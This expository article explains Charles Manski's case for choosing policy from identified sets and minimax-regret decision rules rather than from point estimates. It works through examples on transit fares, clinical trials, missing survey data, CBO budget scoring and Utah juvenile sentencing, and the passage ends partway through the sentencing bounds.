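# Choosing Policy from Estimated Models: Charles Manski's Case for Identified Sets and Confidence Sets over Point Estimates

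## Predicting what a policy will do, and choosing under uncertainty

Charles F. Manski is an econometrician at Northwestern University. Much of his work is about how a government should choose between policies when research cannot settle what each would do. Economists who advise governments often build a mathematical model of how people behave, estimate it from data, treat the estimates as correct and recommend the policy that comes out best. Manski objects that this hides how uncertain the estimates are. He thinks the decision maker should consider every possibility that the data and credible assumptions leave open, and choose a policy that does reasonably well across them.

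This approach uses sets of values instead of one best guess. An identified set holds every value that would remain possible even with unlimited data. A confidence set, which a researcher computes from a sample, allows for chance variation in that sample. Manski has long based decisions on identified sets. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski 2019, published in *Econometrica* in 2021) left decisions with confidence sets for future research, and other economists have since taken up the topic.

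### A model of bus and train fares

Suppose a city is considering free buses and trains. It knows how many people ride at today's fare, but it has never charged a fare of zero. *Optimal Urban Transportation Policy* (Almagro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of question for Chicago, where the full fare was $2.25 on a bus and $2.50 on a train.

They start from how a traveller chooses. Someone who wants to cross the city at a certain hour can take a bus, a train, a taxi, a ride-hailing car or perhaps a car of their own, or can walk, cycle or stay put. Each motorised option $j$ has a value to person $i$, which in slightly simplified notation is

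$$u_{ij} = \xi_j + \alpha_T T_j + \alpha_{p,i}\, p_j + \epsilon_{ij},$$

and the traveller takes the option with the highest value. $T_j$ is the travel time, including walking and waiting, and $p_j$ is the price. $\xi_j$ stands for whatever else makes the option attractive to people in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ for this person's own leanings. The parameters $\alpha_T$ and $\alpha_{p,i}$ measure how much a minute and a dollar count against an option.

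Estimating the model means finding the parameter values at which it reproduces the choices people made. The data cover January 2020 and include nearly all public transport trips and every taxi and ride-hailing trip. Nobody records car trips, so the economists estimated total travel from mobile-phone locations and subtracted the other trips. Ride-hailing companies charge more when many people want a ride, so simply comparing prices with trips could suggest that high prices attract customers. To avoid this error, Almagro and colleagues used a surcharge on downtown rides at peak hours, which changed the price for reasons unrelated to demand. Their estimates imply that an hour of travel time is worth about $8 to travellers in the poorest fifth and $57 to those in the richest.

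After estimating the parameters, they could put a new fare into the equation, work out what each type of traveller would now choose, adjust travel times for the change in traffic, and repeat until choices and travel times were consistent. The result is a counterfactual prediction of what would happen, according to the model, under a policy that is not in force. If Chicago could ignore its transport budget, the best plan would cut fares and run more services, gaining $3.44 million a week. If it had to balance that budget from fares alone, fares would have to rise and the gain would fall to $0.60 million. With a charge on driving as well, public transport could be almost free, with about a third more buses and trains, and the gain would reach $6.56 million.

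Economists call a model of this sort structural, meaning that its parameters are assumed to stay the same when someone changes the conditions around them (*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, 2024). In 1943 Trygve Haavelmo compared the economic planner with an astronomer, who cannot interfere with the planets and needs only a description that keeps fitting. The planner means to change the economy, and so has to know which parts of it will not change in response. Blundell (2017), in *What Have We Learned from Structural Models?*, distinguishes structural models from "reduced-form" ones by their ability to make counterfactual predictions. Reduced-form models typically measure the effect of a policy that already exists.

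Such predictions can be checked if the policy later goes ahead. In the early 1970s Daniel McFadden's team surveyed travellers around San Francisco and used a model of individual choice to forecast demand for BART, a rail system that had not yet opened. According to McFadden's account in Access Magazine, the official forecast gave BART about 15 percent of trips to work, the team's model gave 6.3 percent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. But he added that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. These errors offset each other in this forecast but might not in another, so the same model might have done badly at predicting, say, the value of station car parks.

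### Two sources of doubt

A prediction can be uncertain because the sample is small, or because the assumptions are too weak to determine the answer, however large the sample. Tjalling Koopmans formalized this distinction in 1949, and Manski (2026) builds on it in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. The first problem is statistical and shrinks as observations accumulate. The second is a problem of identification, and only better data or stronger assumptions can reduce it.

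Suppose a city gives free bus passes to a random sample of drivers to see how many switch to the bus. Chance greatly affects the result with ten drivers but hardly affects it with a hundred thousand. If a third of the drivers never report back, though, a larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because a third of the answers will still be missing. The city cannot learn how those drivers travelled without assuming something about them.

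Structural models have both problems, and the second is harder to see because the model always produces a number. Todd and Wolpin (2023), who favour structural models, concede in *The Best of Both Worlds* that estimation nearly always needs extra assumptions about mathematical form, which researchers choose partly for ease of computation. Models with different structures can also fit the same data equally well. The Chicago study uses millions of trips, so sampling error is probably minor, and its assumptions matter more. For instance, it holds every traveller's origin and destination fixed, although people may move house when driving becomes more expensive. Almagro and colleagues cite other work on road pricing in which allowing for such moves lowered the estimated welfare effects by around 20 percent in one case and raised them by 10 and 18 percent in two others.

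A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions than a model. But Attanasio and Blair (2018) point out in *Structural Modelling in Policymaking* that trials can answer only a narrow part of the questions policy design raises, and that some policies are unsuited to a trial. A city that wants to compare many combinations of fares, timetables and road charges will usually need a model.

### The planner's problem

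Manski calls the decision maker the planner. The planner must choose from a set $C$ of possible policies without knowing the true state of the world, meaning the facts that determine how well each policy would do. For fares, these include how readily drivers would switch. The state space $S$ is the list of all states the planner thinks possible. The planner has to judge which states belong on it, though research can rule some out. Manski notes that the theory does not help with possibilities that nobody thought to include.

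Welfare, $w(c,s)$, is a number that measures how good policy $c$ would be if $s$ were the true state. Deciding what to count as welfare is a value judgment. Almagro and colleagues add travellers' benefits minus what they pay, the city's revenue minus its costs, and private operators' profits, then subtract environmental harm.

When the planner doesn't know the true state, the one nearly uncontroversial principle is dominance, which means rejecting a policy if some other policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In the invented example below, the states differ in how many drivers would switch to public transport, and welfare is measured in millions of dollars a week compared with today's fare.

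| Policy | Few switch | Half switch | Most switch | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Halve the fare | −3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| Make travel free | −6 | 5 | 10 | 3 | −6 | 6 |

A fourth plan, to halve the fare and cut the night buses, might yield −4, 3 and 5. Halving the fare alone dominates it, so the planner can rule it out. None of the three policies in the table dominates another, and decision theorists disagree about how to choose among them.

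A planner who can attach believable probabilities to the states can maximise subjective expected welfare. Writing $\pi$ for those probabilities, the planner solves

$$\max_{c \in C} \int w(c,s)\, d\pi(s).$$

With three states, the integral is a weighted average. If the states are equally likely, free travel has the highest average, 3. But the best choice depends on the weights. At probabilities of 55, 25 and 20 percent, halving the fare is best, averaging 0.3 against 0 for keeping the current fare and −0.05 for free travel. At 80, 10 and 10 percent, keeping the current fare is best.

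Someone with no credible probabilities to offer might look only at the worst that each policy could bring. This is the maximin criterion,

$$\max_{c \in C}\, \min_{s \in S}\, w(c,s),$$

and it favours keeping the fare, whose worst result is 0 against −3 and −6.

The minimax-regret criterion, which Manski himself mostly uses, also does without probabilities. Regret is the welfare the planner loses in a given state by not having chosen the best policy for that state. If most drivers would switch, free travel yields 10, so keeping the fare carries a regret of 10 and halving it a regret of 4. The planner finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy for which it is smallest:

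$$\min_{c \in C}\, \max_{s \in S}\, \Big[\max_{d \in C} w(d,s) - w(c,s)\Big].$$

That means halving the fare, which has a largest regret of 4. It is never more than 4 worse than the best policy, though it is not the best in any of the three states.

Maximin and minimax regret, which people sometimes confuse, lead to the same choice when the best achievable welfare is the same in every state, since regret is then a fixed number minus welfare. In the table, though, the best achievable welfare ranges from 0 to 10. A maximin planner ignores the 10 million a week that the city might be passing up, while a planner who minimises maximum regret counts it as a loss.

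### Rules that the planner fixes before seeing the data

So far the planner has had no sample data. The mathematician Abraham Wald worked out how to include them in papers from 1939 onward and a 1950 book. In his approach, the planner chooses a rule before seeing the sample. This rule, called a statistical decision function and written $c(\cdot)$, assigns a policy to every sample $\psi$ that might be drawn. The planner judges the rule by how it would perform over repeated samples, in each state separately.

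Return to the table, and suppose that "few", "half" and "most" mean that 20, 50 and 80 percent of drivers would switch. The city gives free passes to ten drivers at random, and all ten report back. One possible rule is to make travel free if at least four of them switch, and otherwise to keep the fare. In the first state the chance that four or more of the ten switch is about 12 percent, by the ordinary binomial formula. So the rule costs the city 6 million with probability 0.12 and nothing otherwise, an expected welfare of −0.73. The same sum for the other states, and for two neighbouring rules, gives this:

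| Make travel free if at least | Few switch | Half switch | Most switch | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 switch | −1.93 | 4.73 | 10.00 | 1.93 |
| 4 of 10 switch | −0.73 | 4.14 | 9.99 | 0.86 |
| 5 of 10 switch | −0.20 | 3.12 | 9.94 | 1.88 |

The three criteria carry over with one change: expected welfare over samples, which Manski writes $E_s\{w[c(\psi),s]\}$, takes the place of $w(c,s)$. For minimax regret the problem becomes

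$$\min_{c(\cdot)}\, \max_{s \in S}\, \Big[\max_{d \in C} w(d,s) - E_s\{w[c(\psi),s]\}\Big].$$

A threshold of four has the smallest maximum regret of any threshold from one to ten. Its maximum regret is 0.86, far below 4, the lowest the planner could achieve without data. A maximin planner would keep the fare whatever the sample of ten drivers showed, because any rule that sometimes lowers the fare has negative expected welfare in the first state.

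When a rule chooses between two policies, its regret in a state is the probability of picking the worse one times the welfare lost by doing so. A conventional statistical test would instead limit the chance of making travel free when that is harmful to 5 percent, which rules out the threshold of four and leads to five. In the middle state, this stricter rule mistakenly keeps the fare 38 percent of the time, at a cost of 5 million a week. Manski objects that such tests control how often errors occur without accounting for how large they are.

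Wald judged rules by their average performance across samples, but Manski and Aleksey Tetenov have also studied judging them by quantiles of welfare. Wald wrote in terms of losses and called the average loss "risk", which still confuses people who take the word to mean known probabilities.

Manski stresses that the theory prescribes reasonable ways to choose under uncertainty and makes no claim about how officials actually behave. It is hard to apply. Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, describes three nested calculations: average a rule's welfare over samples, find the average or the extreme of the results across states, and then search across all rules. These can be done on paper for ten drivers and three states, but a realistic problem may have infinitely many states and no short list of rules. The division of work between researchers and planners is another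 obstacle. Wald imagined one person who sees the data and then acts, but in practice planners must rely on what researchers choose to report.

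## The case against acting on a single estimate

Manski uses the term as-if optimization for treating an estimate as correct and choosing the policy that looks best under it. Other econometricians call this "plug-in" or "two-step" decision making. The researcher first specifies a model. Its model space $S_m$ lists the states of the world that the model allows, and it may leave out some that the planner thinks possible. From a sample $\psi$ the researcher computes a point estimate $s(\psi)$, which is one state in the model space. The planner then solves

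$$\max_{c \in C} w[c, s(\psi)].$$

Acting on a single estimate takes much less computation than applying Wald's theory, because the planner considers one sample and one state and doesn't have to search across decision rules. Almagro and colleagues calculated Chicago's best fares this way, taking as given their estimates of how travellers value time and money.

The procedure can work well. In the example of the city that gave free bus passes to ten drivers, the analyst might pick the state that makes the observed number of switchers most probable. That state is "few" if three drivers switch and "half" if four do. Free travel is the best policy under both "half" and "most", so the city makes travel free when at least four drivers switch. The same threshold minimises maximum regret.

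Suppose the analyst's model includes an assumption borrowed from another city, that at least half of drivers will switch. The estimate can then only be "half" or "most", so the city makes travel free whatever the sample contains. If only 20 percent would really switch, the city loses 6 million a week, even after a trial with ten thousand drivers. Within the model the rule has zero regret, because free travel is best in both of the states the model allows. Across all three states its maximum regret is 6 million a week, compared with 4 million if the city halves the fare without any trial.

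### Manski's argument

Manski starts from the fact that a policy's welfare depends on the true state, not the estimated one, so an estimate matters to the planner only through the choice it leads to. In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021), he applies this to a doctor who must choose between watching a patient and treating them aggressively. Watching has a value of 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient is ill. Aggressive treatment, such as surgery that always removes a tumour, has the same value $U$ in both cases, between 0 and 1. If the probability of illness is $p$, watching has an expected value of $1-p$, so treatment is better whenever $p$ exceeds $1-U$.

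The doctor therefore only needs to know which side of the threshold $p$ falls on. Suppose $U$ is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.55. An estimate of 0.9 leads to the right treatment, even though it is much further off than an estimate of 0.49, which leads to the wrong one. That mistake lowers expected welfare by only 0.05.

Econometricians usually defend an estimator by proving that the estimate settles on the true state as the sample grows without limit, and by working out how fast it does so. These results assume that the model is correct. If it is wrong, the estimate typically settles on whichever state in the model fits the data best, as it would settle on "half" in the city with the borrowed assumption. The results also describe unlimited samples, which the planner doesn't have.

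How much this matters depends on the decision. With $U$ at one half and no data, the doctor's maximum regret is 1/2. Suppose the doctor observes one similar patient, picked at random, and uses that patient's condition to estimate $p$ as either 0 or 1. This estimate is very crude, but acting on it cuts maximum regret to 1/16. If the treatment is so harsh that $U$ is only 0.1, however, the same procedure has a maximum regret of about 0.20, compared with 0.10 for a doctor who ignores the observation and always chooses to watch.

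Manski concludes that a planner should judge as-if optimization like any other rule, by its expected welfare

$$E_s\{w[c(s(\psi)), s]\}$$

in every state $s$ of the state space $S$, at the sample size actually available. Using the model space instead would repeat the mistake of the city with the borrowed assumption. He doesn't conclude that planners should give up models. The statistician George Box wrote that "All models are wrong, but some are useful", and Manski gives the second half a definite meaning. A model is useful for a decision if the rule built on it has acceptably high expected welfare across the state space, compared with what is possible. Even a model that nobody believes could pass.

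Economists already check their models, but these checks do not settle what the planner should do. A specification test can reveal that the data contradict a model. It would very probably reject the borrowed assumption if ten thousand drivers took part and two thousand switched. The city would still have to set a fare, and econometricians do not agree on what to do when the data refute a model. Forecasters compare past predictions with outcomes, and computer scientists test predictions on data they have held back. Manski objects that such comparisons measure accuracy in one particular sample and usually ignore the consequences of each error. A sensitivity analysis repeats the estimation under several sets of assumptions. It gives the planner some reassurance if the same policy comes out best every time, but no rule for choosing if the best policy changes with the assumptions.

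Another response is to prefer the simplest model that fits. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that the choice among hypotheses equally consistent with the evidence must be partly arbitrary, but that "simplicity" and "fruitfulness" are relevant to it. Manski replies that he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and that Friedman never explained why a scientist should pick only one. A simple model is easier to compute and check, so it makes sense to start with one, but that is a weak reason to ignore the alternatives when a policy depends on them.

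A harder objection is that the planner's state space is also an assumption. The analyst who ruled out "few" could answer that a list of three states is no less arbitrary than a list of two. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) concede much of this. They now call their earlier advice to use a "realistic" state space too loose, and the sharp division between possible and impossible states too rigid. They propose giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not sum to one, so a planner can change the number for one state without changing the others.

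One of Dominitz and Manski's criteria weights the regret in each state by the state's degree of membership. In the table of fares, the largest regret is 4 for halving the fare and 6 for free travel, which occurs when few drivers switch. If the planner gives "few" a membership of less than two thirds and the other states full membership, the largest weighted regret for free travel falls below 4, and the planner chooses free travel. The planner no longer has to declare "few" possible or impossible, but must still choose a number for its membership. Dominitz and Manski leave to future research whether decision makers find this helpful.

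### Haavelmo's doubts and the Cowles economists

Manski finds doubts about the two-step procedure in Trygve Haavelmo's 1944 thesis, which gave econometrics its basis in probability. In a chapter on prediction, Haavelmo warned that the "seemingly logical 'two-step' procedure" of estimating a distribution and then deriving a prediction from it might not be very efficient. He suggested instead using the method of Wald, whom he had come to know in the United States, and choosing the prediction rule whose largest expected loss is smallest. But he expected "considerable mathematical problems and heavy algebra", and in the next section he sketched an example of the two-step procedure.

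In 1950 Hodges and Lehmann solved a problem of this kind. The task is to predict an outcome between 0 and 1 from a random sample of $N$ observations, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. The two-step answer is the sample average $\mu_N$. The prediction that minimises maximum regret is

$$\frac{\mu_N\sqrt{N} + \tfrac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{N}+1},$$

which pulls the average toward one half. If 20 of 25 drivers switch to the bus, the average is 0.8 and this formula gives 0.75. Its maximum regret is $1/[4(\sqrt{N}+1)^2]$, against $1/(4N)$ for the average. That is 31 percent lower with 25 observations but only 2 percent lower with ten thousand. So Haavelmo was right that the two-step procedure can fall short, but with a correct model and a large sample it falls short by very little.

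Other econometricians did not follow up his suggestion. Much of the field's early work came from the Cowles Commission, a research organisation. None of the contributors to its 1950 volume mentioned statistical decision theory, and in the 1953 volume only Koopmans and William Hood did. They acknowledged that someone who had one well-defined prediction to make, and knew how much harm each error would do, could choose an estimation method to suit. But they wanted estimates of structural parameters, which they described as "raw materials, to be processed further" for a wide variety of problems.

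It is sensible for economists to produce estimates and leave the decisions to others. A transport authority, a road builder and a tax office can all use the same estimate of what an hour of travel time is worth, and the economist who produced it can't foresee every use. But perhaps nobody then checks how well the resulting decisions perform. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the field, Manski was the first to apply statistical decision theory to policy choice, in a 2004 paper, half a century after Koopmans and Hood's work.

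### Choosing the treatment with the better average

Some as-if decisions perform very well. In a randomised trial of two treatments, a planner can adopt the one with the better average result in the sample, treating the sample averages as if they were the population averages. Manski calls this the empirical success rule. In *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, Stoye (2009) calculated exact regret, without large-sample approximations. He found that the rule minimises maximum regret, exactly or nearly so, in balanced trials of moderate size, where equal numbers receive each treatment. For small samples and certain designs, it differs significantly from the rule that minimises maximum regret.

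Medical researchers more often rely on a hypothesis test. They keep the existing treatment unless the trial gives strong evidence, usually at the 5 percent level, that the new one is better. In a trial with 100 patients on each treatment, about half of whom recover, the new treatment's recovery rate must be about 12 percentage points higher in the sample to pass a one-sided test, by the usual normal approximation. If the new treatment is really 10 points better, it is rejected 59 percent of the time under the test, and the expected loss in the recovery rate is 5.9 points. Under the empirical success rule, it is rejected 8 percent of the time, and the expected loss is 0.8 points. Across all the states, the largest expected loss is about 1.2 points under the empirical success rule and 5.9 under the test.

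Manski and Tetenov compared hypothesis tests with the empirical success rule over a wide range of sample sizes and trial designs, and the rule always came much closer to the best achievable result. Manski also objects that researchers conventionally accept a 5 percent chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10 to 20 percent chance of missing one that is, although the theory of testing gives no reason why patients should prefer one error to the other. He adds that the standard theory does not extend easily to trials of more than two treatments. A doctor may have good reasons to favor the established treatment, such as the cost of switching or side effects too rare to appear in a trial. But the measure of welfare can include these reasons, so that others can see how much weight each one is given.

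*Smaller clinical trials for decision making*, a case study, used data from a completed trial of an intervention that saved money and improved health. When the researchers reduced the sample size, the test became more likely to miss statistical significance, but an economic analysis of the same data still supported adopting the intervention.

The empirical success rule depends on random assignment. Manski gives an example using data that he and Daniel Nagin collected on young male offenders in Utah. Judges sent 11 percent of them to residential confinement, and 23 percent of that group committed no new offence within two years. Of the other 89 percent, 41 percent committed no new offence. A planner who applied the empirical success rule would confine nobody.

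But judges don't sentence at random, and they may have confined the boys most likely to offend again. If a planner knows nothing about how each group would have fared under the other sentence, the share who stay out of trouble could range from 3 to 92 percent if the state confined everyone and from 36 to 47 percent if it confined no one. The maximum regret is 0.45 for confining everyone, about the gap between 47 and 3 percent, and 0.55 for confining no one, about the gap between 92 and 36 percent. A planner who wants to minimize maximum regret should confine everyone.

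The example shows that the choice of policy depends on the assumption of random sentencing. Without it, the same figures support confinement instead. They still don't justify confining every young offender in Utah, because the measure of welfare counts only new offences and leaves out the cost of confinement and the harm it does. Confinement also comes out ahead partly because judges used it so rarely that the data barely limit how well it might work for the other 89 percent.

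### Strong assumptions as the price of a prediction

Economists who build structural models reply that a planner can't predict the effect of an untried policy without assuming a good deal. Kenneth Wolpin made this case, mostly through examples, in his 2013 book *The Limits of Inference without Theory*. Rust's review of the book, *The Limits of Inference with Theory* (2014), contrasted it with Manski's work. Manski and other sceptics worry that wrong assumptions could lead to bad policy. Wolpin answers that assumptions could also be right, or close enough to be useful, and that economists improve their theories by testing them against data.

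His best evidence comes from Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid families whose children attended school. Mexico introduced it as an experiment, with a treatment group and a control group. Petra Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of schooling and family size using only the control group, then predicted how the treatment group would respond. Rust judges the predictions reasonably accurate. This was a demanding test because none of the families used to estimate the model had received the subsidy.

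A planner can't tell from one such success which model to trust next time. McFadden's forecast for BART was also nearly exact, and he thought that was partly luck. Rust, who builds structural models and agrees with Wolpin overall, wrote in 2014 that there were still relatively few clear cases in which such models had measurably improved policy. He doubts that any parameters stay truly fixed when policy changes. Like Todd and Wolpin, he concedes that the models need extra assumptions made for convenience.

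Manski accepts that data without assumptions lead to no useful conclusions. But he objects to adding assumptions until only one answer remains, because he holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) calls the policies that structural researchers derive from point estimates "ostensibly optimal". With weaker assumptions, a researcher would report a range of possible effects and leave the planner to choose under uncertainty.

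Manski is at least as critical of economists who avoid structural models by studying only what an experiment can measure. Some estimate the local average treatment effect, the effect on people whose treatment a particular intervention changes. In the city with the free passes, that could mean the effect of bus travel on drivers who ride only if someone gives them a pass. The estimate may be credible, but a city considering free travel for everybody needs to know the effect on everybody. Manski says these researchers sacrifice relevance to get an exact number, and he cites the statistician John Tukey, who preferred "an approximate answer to the right question" to an exact answer to the wrong one.

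Manski and the structural modellers both want to know what would happen to the whole population under the proposed policy. The modellers can fairly say that a wide range may give the planner little guidance, but a single figure that rests on a doubtful assumption gives no better guidance and doesn't show the uncertainty.

### Incredible certitude and the cost of legislation

Manski also objects to single estimates on grounds of honesty. In a working paper on policy analysis, he complained that economists regularly make exact predictions from unsupported assumptions and rarely express uncertainty. He calls this incredible certitude, meaning certainty that the evidence doesn't warrant. One form is conventional certitude, a prediction that people generally accept although it may not be true. Another is dueling certitudes, in which researchers who start from different assumptions make confident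 but contradictory predictions. Other forms include choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion fixed in advance and extrapolating well beyond what the data support. He blames incentives, since journals and colleagues reward strong findings and the public wants clear answers.

Manski's usual example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which by law must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves. CBO (2025) explains that each estimate is a specific amount over ten years, not a range, and generally reflects the middle of the likely outcomes. For a 2023 railway safety bill, for example, the agency predicted the cost of emergency responses to spills of hazardous materials. It expected about 80 incidents a year at an average of $230,000 each, or about $18 million a year, but warned that the worst could cost several times the average. For a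 bill that gave members of the armed forces longer to decide whether to pay into an education benefit, it had limited information and assumed that 75 percent would pay.

CBO's single estimates may be the best available guesses, and its analysts clearly consider alternatives. In 2012 the Supreme Court let states opt out of expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and the analysts weighed the probabilities of various outcomes and aimed for the middle. But a legislator who sees only the final figure can't tell a bill with predictable costs from one whose costs depend on rare accidents.

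CBO (2014) defends point estimates on practical grounds, stating that the congressional budget process requires them, for example to track approved legislation and to enforce the pay-as-you-go law. The same presentation includes ranges for two ways of using bids to set payments in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Under one of them, the central estimate was that federal spending on those affected would fall by 11 percent, with a range of 9 to 14. The central estimate for beneficiaries' own payments was a rise of 11 percent, with a range from a fall of 2 percent to a rise of 24. The two central estimates alone would not have shown that the saving to the government was fairly secure but the added burden on patients was not.

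Manski proposes that CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill. Where the rules require one number, Manski (2014) suggests that the agency use a fixed convention to pick a point within the range. He praises CBO's reputation for impartiality but worries that legislators will eventually stop accepting its scores if it keeps claiming more certainty than it has. He was an outside reviewer of an early draft of the 2025 document, which still describes single figures.

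The proposal would fit the existing budget rules without much trouble, but a low and a high score mean little unless CBO also explains how it chose them. The range might cover nine outcomes in ten or only half of them, and for an unprecedented law CBO may have no sound way to tell which.

Climate researchers run many models, which give different forecasts, and have often averaged them because they believed that policymakers needed a single figure. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, objects that giving every model equal weight has no compelling basis. He also finds dueling certitudes in two American reports from 2025. In July the Department of Energy released a report by five scientists known for contrarian views, who argued that aggressive measures to cut emissions could do more harm than good. In September the National Academies released one by sixteen researchers,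 who cited no contrarian work and concluded that emissions threaten health and welfare. Manski faults both groups for describing costs and benefits in general terms without weighing them numerically.

Manski treats the scientific consensus on climate as a case of conventional certitude, which seems too strong. The evidence that people are warming the planet is much firmer than any estimate of how much a given emissions policy would cost or save, and his complaint applies mainly to those estimates.

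### Whether officials and the public can use a range

Manski (2018) concluded in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* that the reasons advisers often give for false precision justify it in limited contexts at most. These reasons include the claims that officials want one number and that admitting uncertainty would damage public trust.

*Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, an interview study, examined the debate over a minimum price for alcohol in the United Kingdom, in which supporters relied on a model from Sheffield. Many interviewees thought that advocates had not made the model's uncertainty clear enough. One academic didn't expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35" but wanted them to acknowledge that the figures came from a model, since they would otherwise be open to criticism if the predicted benefits failed to appear. Those who presented the Sheffield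 results knew the danger of sounding too certain, and said that communicating risk was difficult.

Evidence on trust is limited. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, found no studies of how people react to uncertainty in economic statistics. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on facts and numbers in the news, with 5,780 participants in all and one experiment on the BBC News website. They gave people figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People who saw the statement regarded the figures as less certain, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. This is encouraging for Manski's proposal, which expresses uncertainty as a low and a high score. But the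 experiments tested the trust of ordinary readers, and a legislator might still cite whichever end of the range suited an argument.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses food risks for the European Union. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* responds to one of the usual objections from officials, that decision makers need to know whether a substance is safe, not how probable it is that it is safe. The reply is that "safe" already implies some acceptable level of certainty. Once someone has defined that level, scientists can assess the uncertainty in full and still answer yes or no.

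## Identified sets: what unlimited data would still leave open

The identified set contains every value that unlimited data and the stated assumptions would leave possible, and no others. An agency that publishes a range instead of a single figure can use this set to decide where the range ends.

To make this exact, let $\theta$ be the quantity of interest, such as the share of drivers who would switch to a free bus. Let $Q$ be a full account of how people behave and how their answers reach the researcher. Each $Q$ implies a value $\theta(Q)$ and a distribution $P_Q$ of the data that the researcher would see. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every account that the assumptions allow, and $P$ is the distribution that unlimited data would reveal, the identified set is

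$$\{\theta(Q) : Q \in \mathcal{Q} \text{ and } P_Q = P\}.$$

Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls the values in this set observationally equivalent, because more data of the same kind could never distinguish them. The quantity is point-identified if the set holds one value, and partially identified if it holds more than one but not every logically possible value. If the set is empty, the assumptions contradict the data. Researchers sometimes compute an "outer region" instead because it is easier. This region contains the whole identified set plus some values that a fuller analysis would rule out, but it can be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether a policy does any harm.

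Ragnar Frisch worked out such bounds in 1934, before they had a name, for the slope of a line relating two quantities when researchers measure one of them with error. But for most of the twentieth century, econometricians treated a quantity as either identified or not, and added assumptions until it was identified.

### When some answers are missing

Take the city that gave free bus passes to a random sample of drivers. Let $y$ be 1 for a driver who switches to the bus and 0 for one who doesn't. The share who switch in the whole population is

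$$E(y) = E(y \mid \text{observed})\,P(\text{observed}) + E(y \mid \text{missing})\,P(\text{missing}).$$

Suppose 80 percent of drivers report back and 45 percent of those have switched. With unlimited data the city would know these numbers exactly, but $E(y \mid \text{missing})$, the share of switchers among drivers who never report, could still be anything from 0 to 1. So the overall share of switchers could be any value from $0.45 \times 0.8 = 0.36$ to $0.36 + 0.2 = 0.56$. This range is the identified set, and its width equals the share of missing answers.

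The same derivation works for the mean of any outcome with a known minimum and maximum, once the researcher rescales the outcome to run from 0 to 1. The derivation fails for an outcome with no upper limit, such as income, because a few enormous missing values could make the mean arbitrarily high. The researcher can still bound the share of people who earn less than a given amount, since a share always lies between 0 and 1.

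Most researchers would avoid the range by assuming that the data are missing at random, meaning that the drivers who didn't report behaved like those who did. This assumption gives an answer of 45 percent, but Manski thinks it is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. For example, the drivers who didn't return the form may be the ones who threw the pass away.

Now suppose the city needs one figure for its budget and wants to keep the squared error small, as in Hodges and Lehmann's prediction problem. If it knew the ends of the range, it would minimise maximum regret by choosing the midpoint, 46 percent. In practice it has only $K$ answers, so it uses their average in place of the true share among drivers who report. Manski calls the result the midpoint predictor. He and Dominitz showed that its maximum regret is

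$$\frac{1}{4}\left[\frac{P(\text{observed})^2}{K} + P(\text{missing})^2\right].$$

An estimate's average squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. An average of $K$ outcomes between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$, and the predictor multiplies this average by the share observed, which gives the first term. The predictor counts half of the missing drivers as switchers. If all of them switched, or none did, it is off by half the share missing, and squaring that gives the second term. Only the first term shrinks as $K$ grows.

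| Answers received | 80% respond | 90% respond | Everyone responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0164 | 0.0106 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.0116 | 0.0045 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0027 | 0.0003 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0 |

With 80 percent responding and 100 answers, maximum regret is 0.0116. Unlimited data would lower it only to 0.0100, which corresponds to an error of ten percentage points. Twenty-five answers to a survey that everyone completes would also give 0.0100. A city with money left over should therefore spend it on following up with the drivers who didn't reply. The formula assumes that the city knows the response rate and fixes the number of answers in advance. Without those conditions, Manski computed maximum regret numerically for samples of 25 to 100 people and found that missing answers were the main problem whenever fewer than about 70 percent responded.

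An analyst who assumes that answers are missing at random would predict the plain average of the answers received. In the worst case, everyone who replies has switched and nobody else has, so the average is wrong by the entire missing share, or 20 points. Its maximum regret with unlimited data is 0.04, four times that of the midpoint predictor. The average does much better if the city believes that the share of switchers among silent drivers is within 20 points of the 45 percent among those who replied. The identified set then shrinks to 41 to 49 percent, with a midpoint of 45. The analyst makes the same prediction from a much stronger assumption, and misses the eight-point range around it.

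### Sentencing young offenders in Utah

A planner comparing policies always lacks some outcomes, because nobody can observe how a person would have fared under a policy he did not experience. The Utah sentencing records, for example, cover all male offenders born from 1970 to 1974 and convicted before the age of 16, so the main difficulty is these missing outcomes rather than a small sample. Judges confined 11 percent of the offenders. Of those confined, 23 percent committed no new offence within two years, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

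Suppose Utah considers confining every offender. It knows how the 11 percent responded to confinement, but not how the other 89 percent would have responded. Let $q$ be the unknown share of the 89 percent who would have stayed out of trouble if judges had confined them. The overall success rate would be

$$0.11 \times 0.23 + 0.89\,q, \quad \text{which lies between } 0.025 \text{ and } 0.915.$$

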